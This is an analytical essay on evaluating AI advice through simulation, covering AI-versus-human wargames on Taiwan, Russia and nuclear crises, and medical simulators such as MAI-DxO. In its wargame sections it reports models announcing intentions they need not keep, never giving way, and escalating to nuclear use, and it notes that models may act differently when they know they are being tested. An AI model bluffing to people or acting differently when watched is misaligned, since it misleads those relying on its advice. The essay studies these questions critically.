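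In a wargame, players choose actions in an imagined conflict or crisis, and rules or umpires determine the consequences. Governments use wargames partly because real crises are too few and too varied for reweighting to work, and nobody can run a randomised trial of a war.

Suppose a navy must decide whether to escort a merchant ship through a blockade or keep it in port. The navy loses 20 points if it keeps the ship in port. If it escorts the ship, it loses nothing if the other side gives way and 100 points if the other side opens fire. The expert chooses the escort and the AI recommends the port. If the umpires think there is a 10% chance of shooting, the escort loses 10 points on average, so the expert's choice is better. If they think the chance is 30%, it loses 30 points on average and the AI's choice is better. Playing the game a thousand times would measure the umpires' belief more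 precisely, but would not show how a real opponent would behave.

Studies of AI and human players judge the AI by how closely its choices resemble those of human experts, whether it wins under the rules, and how umpires rate its decisions. Resemblance can't show which decision is better. In the blockade example, the AI disagrees with the expert whatever the chance of shooting, yet its choice is better whenever that chance is above 20%. Winning and umpires' ratings are evidence of which decision is better, but only if the rules or the umpires, respectively, are right about the world.

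### Resemblance to human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 actions in total.

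The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six players, including their discussions, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions at similar rates, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "Similar" means only that the researchers could not detect a difference. If half of the 48 human teams chose an action, the human rate alone has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

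Counting matches also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was also the most confrontational of the three models and the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels. All three models are now far out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the design could not have shown whose decisions were better, whichever models were used, because the misfire happened regardless of what the players advised and the designers wrote the scenario so that no action was best.

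Solopova, Skorik and colleagues' *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tested newer models on four crisis exercises that American universities had run with students. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. The models received the same briefings and menus.

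| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. In round 2, no model matched them more than 33% of the time.

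Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement between rounds to the scenarios becoming more complex, but part of it may come from the wildfire exercise, which had only one round. Models and students agreed most on that exercise, and it accounts for about 18 of the 63 choices in round 1 and none of the 45 in round 2. If Gemini had matched the students on 14 of those 18 choices, its agreement on the other exercises in round 1 would have been 44%, and nearly half of its fall would come from leaving out the wildfire.

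The study also had only about one student decision for each choice, so it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. They might have agreed with each other no more often than the models agreed with them. Solopova and colleagues say that agreement does not measure quality, and students would be a weak standard of quality anyway.

An AI whose job is to imitate someone should be judged by how closely its behaviour resembles theirs. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, which began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under military escort. Its five turns covered about a day of the crisis. Afterwards, the attachés and outside specialists on Russia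 assessed how realistically the AI had behaved.

The specialists recognised Russian methods in the AI's mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and media campaigns. When Norway tried to board the platform, for example, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage. But the specialists found it too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which included a penalty for escalating and contained little about Vladimir Putin's personal style.

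An unrealistic opponent would also distort any comparison of the decisions made against it. The AI's replies were the consequences of NATO's actions, so a Russia that always stays calm makes bold moves by NATO look safer than they are.

### Winning under the rules

The institute's earlier exercise came closer to comparing human and AI decisions. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game in which an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked attempts to help it. A human team and GPT-4 separately played the American officials managing the crisis. Institute staff played China and responded separately to the human team's decisions and to GPT-4's.

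The human team threatened force, launched cyber operations and sent ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 focused on diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

The human team won if avoiding an attack counts as winning. But this was a single game, and the Americans who played China may have reacted to threats as Americans would, which Jaffer and Jones call mirror imaging. The China team also overheard some of the human team's meetings. If the China team had believed that Chinese leaders answer threats with force, the same decisions by the human team could have led to an attack.

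Another simulation gave the opposite result for threats, which led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another, with no human players. On each turn, the two models in a game chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to be true. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only that model.

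Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Three of them matched a model against a copy of itself. The published win rates imply these records for the other 18:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two were equally good in both conditions, a complete reversal like this would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the deadline probably mattered. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and three games per condition are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the deadline's. Anyone using these results to choose an adviser would need to know whether the next crisis will have a deadline.

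Winning can also be a poor measure of a good decision. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, but a real nuclear war could leave both countries worse off than if either had given way. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, which may be sensible under rules that reward winning. A researcher who wanted to judge the decisions by their effect on the two populations would have to rescore the games by each side's losses, and the ranking of the models might change.

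### Plans scored by umpires

In September 2025, the US Air Force compared AI tools with human planners in an experiment called DASH 3. Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought tools for producing courses of action, which are plans for who does what and in what order. American, Canadian and British military staff worked with the tools in a simulated battle.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners'. The tools produced plans in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

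The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, so it may be partly due to luck. If all seven tools produced valid plans 90% of the time and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97%. But this kind of luck could not explain a gap as wide as 97% to 48%.

A fairer comparison would test the human planners on a familiar kind of scenario. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training does not typically cover the kind used in the experiment. Henley does not report who scored the plans or whether the scorers knew which ones came from software, so the biases that affect expert panels could also have affected the scores.

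To produce a valid plan, the tools had to allow for fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Umpires can check some of these without guessing how the enemy will react, because a plan in which an aircraft runs out of fuel is wrong whatever the enemy does. Like the consistency checks described earlier, these checks give strong evidence that a plan is wrong but only weak evidence that it is good, because one valid plan could win the battle and another lose it.

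The scores can also change quickly. In the previous experiment, DASH 2, the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. For each problem, a commander can carry out only one or a few, so the result in practice would depend on how well people choose among them.

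Neither set of scores measures that choice. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. To find out whether the tools improve planning, the Air Force would also need to compare the scores of final plans from people who had a tool and people who did not.

Jaffer and Jones found a similar hint that experts with AI might do better than experts alone. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human team had not considered. In the debriefing, team members said they would probably have considered and often adopted such suggestions. But nobody gave them the suggestions during the game, so the effect on their decisions is unknown.

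### Small changes that produce a nuclear war

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe how one change to a wargame altered its outcome. AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

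They contrast this with Payne's simulations, 95% of which involved tactical nuclear weapons. One explanation is that the models tend to escalate. Another, which League and Dawson attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that the models were trained on texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson suggest that the game's goals could be responsible instead.

Other studies fit that suggestion. The AI that played Russia was cautious under instructions that penalised escalation, and GPT-4 tried to calm the crisis over Taiwan. But these studies used different models as well as different goals, and League and Dawson ran each of their three versions only a few times. Players in their games also described their moves freely, whereas players in Payne's chose from a menu.

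They propose an experiment to separate these explanations, using one fixed version of a model and one scenario:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of moves | version 1 | version 2 |
| Menu of moves | version 3 | version 4 |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of goals, and comparing the rows the effect of menus. By the formula used earlier for clinical trials, detecting a fall in nuclear use from 50% to 35% of games takes about 170 games on each side of a comparison. Every game counts in both comparisons, so 340 games would be enough in total. This agrees with League and Dawson's estimate of a few hundred games, and software can play that many in hours.

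Running more games would not remove a bias present in every game. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A thousand games with one model give a precise description of that model under those instructions, but much less evidence about other models or wordings.

Human teams vary more but cost far more to assemble. Their judgements are not fully independent either, since players from the same profession may share assumptions with each other and with the umpires. If all of them believe that a show of force deters an enemy, the umpires will reward shows of force, and an AI that advises against them will lose.

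### Knowing it is a game

Human wargame players know that nobody will die, and the prompts given to AI players usually indicate this too. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate a wargame played by humans, and Jaffer and Jones gave GPT-4 the game's scenario and instructions. A model may give different advice when it treats a crisis as real, and these studies can't show whether it would.

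The same doubt applies to the human players. League and Dawson note that games give people a strong bias towards action. A comparison between AI and human players could still be fair if the game changed the behaviour of both in the same way, but there is no reason to expect this.

A model may also recognise the scenario. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suspect that the model was reproducing history instead of reasoning about the situation. They propose starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step to find where a model stops following it.

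Past crises are of limited use for checking a wargame because historians know only what followed the action a government took. There is no record of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, because none has happened. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with the solutions to mathematical games and with human play, but accept that neither comparison fully solves the problem.

A common defence of wargames is that they were never meant to predict. League and Dawson quote Panda and Reddie's definition of a wargame as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions", and would extend it to decision makers that are not human. On this view, a game succeeds if it reveals how players think, an option they had overlooked or a weakness in a plan. For example, the evacuation plans that the human team had missed were worth considering whether or not the staff members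 playing China had behaved like Chinese leaders.

The defence is sound for that purpose, but anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that the winner made better decisions. They can still cite a wargame to show that a model ignores questions or changes its advice when a deadline appears. To argue from the same game that an AI should replace or overrule a human adviser, they would need to show that the game's rules or umpires respond to decisions as the real world would.

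### Patients made from records

Medicine has more data for building a simulator. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model, which they call a digital twin, on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis at eight hospitals in one American health system. It works like a small language model, except that it predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a blood pressure reading or a drug dose, instead of the next word.

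To test a treatment, the software inserts it into the patient's record and has the model predict how the record would continue, for example over the next 24 hours. It does this for several treatments, scores each simulated future, and recommends the first step of the highest-scoring one. When new measurements arrive, it repeats the process. Doctors can change the goal, for example from survival to a shorter stay, without retraining the model.

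The simulated futures are based on what happened to patients whom doctors chose to treat, so unmeasured confounding affects them too. If doctors give steroids to the patients who look sickest, and the record omits the signs they relied on, the model may predict more deaths whenever the software adds the drug, even if the drug saves lives.

Steroids are a real example of the difficulty. Pickard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a policy learned from records recommended using steroids more sparingly than doctors do, but randomised trials suggest that steroids probably reduce deaths.

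In Pickard and colleagues' own tests, their method did better than other learned policies in simulation, but only about as well as those policies when the team reweighted past records. The result on past records is the more cautious guide, because a search for the best treatment can pick one that looks good only because of errors in the simulator.

### Questioning a simulated case

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, used simulated cases with known correct answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test that both doctors and AI could take.

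Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means the patient's care would remain largely the same.

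MAI-DxO has a single language model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth objects to tests that are expensive and reveal little, and a fifth checks the work for errors.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient had falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

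### Results for tests that nobody ordered

A published case contains only the results of tests that the real doctors ordered or that the article mentions. At first, the Gatekeeper answered requests for any other result with "Not Available". This gave players an unfair clue, since a missing result suggested that they were on the wrong track. It also penalised anyone who took a different but reasonable route to the diagnosis.

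Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without telling the player it was invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

The physicians were looking for faults such as hints, interpretations and results that nobody had requested. A subtler fault is that invented results may match the diagnosis more consistently than real ones do. Suppose a test detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it. In a real hospital, one in five of these patients would test negative. The Gatekeeper has the diagnosis, and if it always supplies the result a textbook would predict, the simulated test never misses the disease. A player who orders two such tests for a patient with the disease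 would always get two positives, but in real patients this would happen only 64% of the time if the errors were independent.

Tidy invented results would favour whoever orders more tests that the published case does not mention. Researchers could reduce the problem by having the Gatekeeper draw each invented result at random, using the test's known error rate. They could also compare accuracy between cases with many invented results and cases with few.

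### Why a known diagnosis helps

The Gatekeeper's invented results may help or mislead a player, but they can't change which disease the patient had, so the final answer is right or wrong by a standard that existed before the simulation. The blockade example had no such standard, because the umpires' belief about the enemy determined which choice was better.

The Judge's marking might still be too generous, especially as it ran on o3, one of the models MAI-DxO used. Nori and colleagues had physicians independently mark 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. The physicians disagreed with the Judge about whether a diagnosis was correct in only five cases, and in four of these they thought the Judge's marking was too strict. Errors in marking are therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between the scores.

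Models may also have read the cases during training. To check for this, the researchers kept back the 56 most recent ones, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

The fullest figures from the *Science* study come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The doctors and MAI-DxO worked separately, so the comparison is between experts alone and AI alone.

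| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without reference materials | 22% |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 36% |
| Journal cases, MAI-DxO | 83% |
| Emergency department cases, doctors | 47% |
| Emergency department cases, MAI-DxO | 80% |

Reference materials raised the doctors' scores by 14 points, so the conditions doctors are given make a large difference. The emergency cases are also important because journals choose cases that are hard for people. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

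The doctors in the study were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO diagnoses these cases better than a generalist working alone, but it does not show how MAI-DxO compares with those specialists or teams.

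Сизов also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the 2025 figures suggest the same. OpenAI's o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO organising the work, it was right in 79.9% at $2,397 per case, so the five roles mainly saved money at that setting.

Cost is a useful second measure because it discourages players from ordering every possible test. But the price of a biopsy doesn't include the bleeding it may cause, and the simulation doesn't include that bleeding either. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a better outcome, as the Penda trial suggested. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about MAI-DxO, whose simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

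Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If MAI-DxO recommends a test that the doctor does not order, no Gatekeeper will supply the result. Some patients will also leave hospital without a confirmed diagnosis, so the study may have selective labels.
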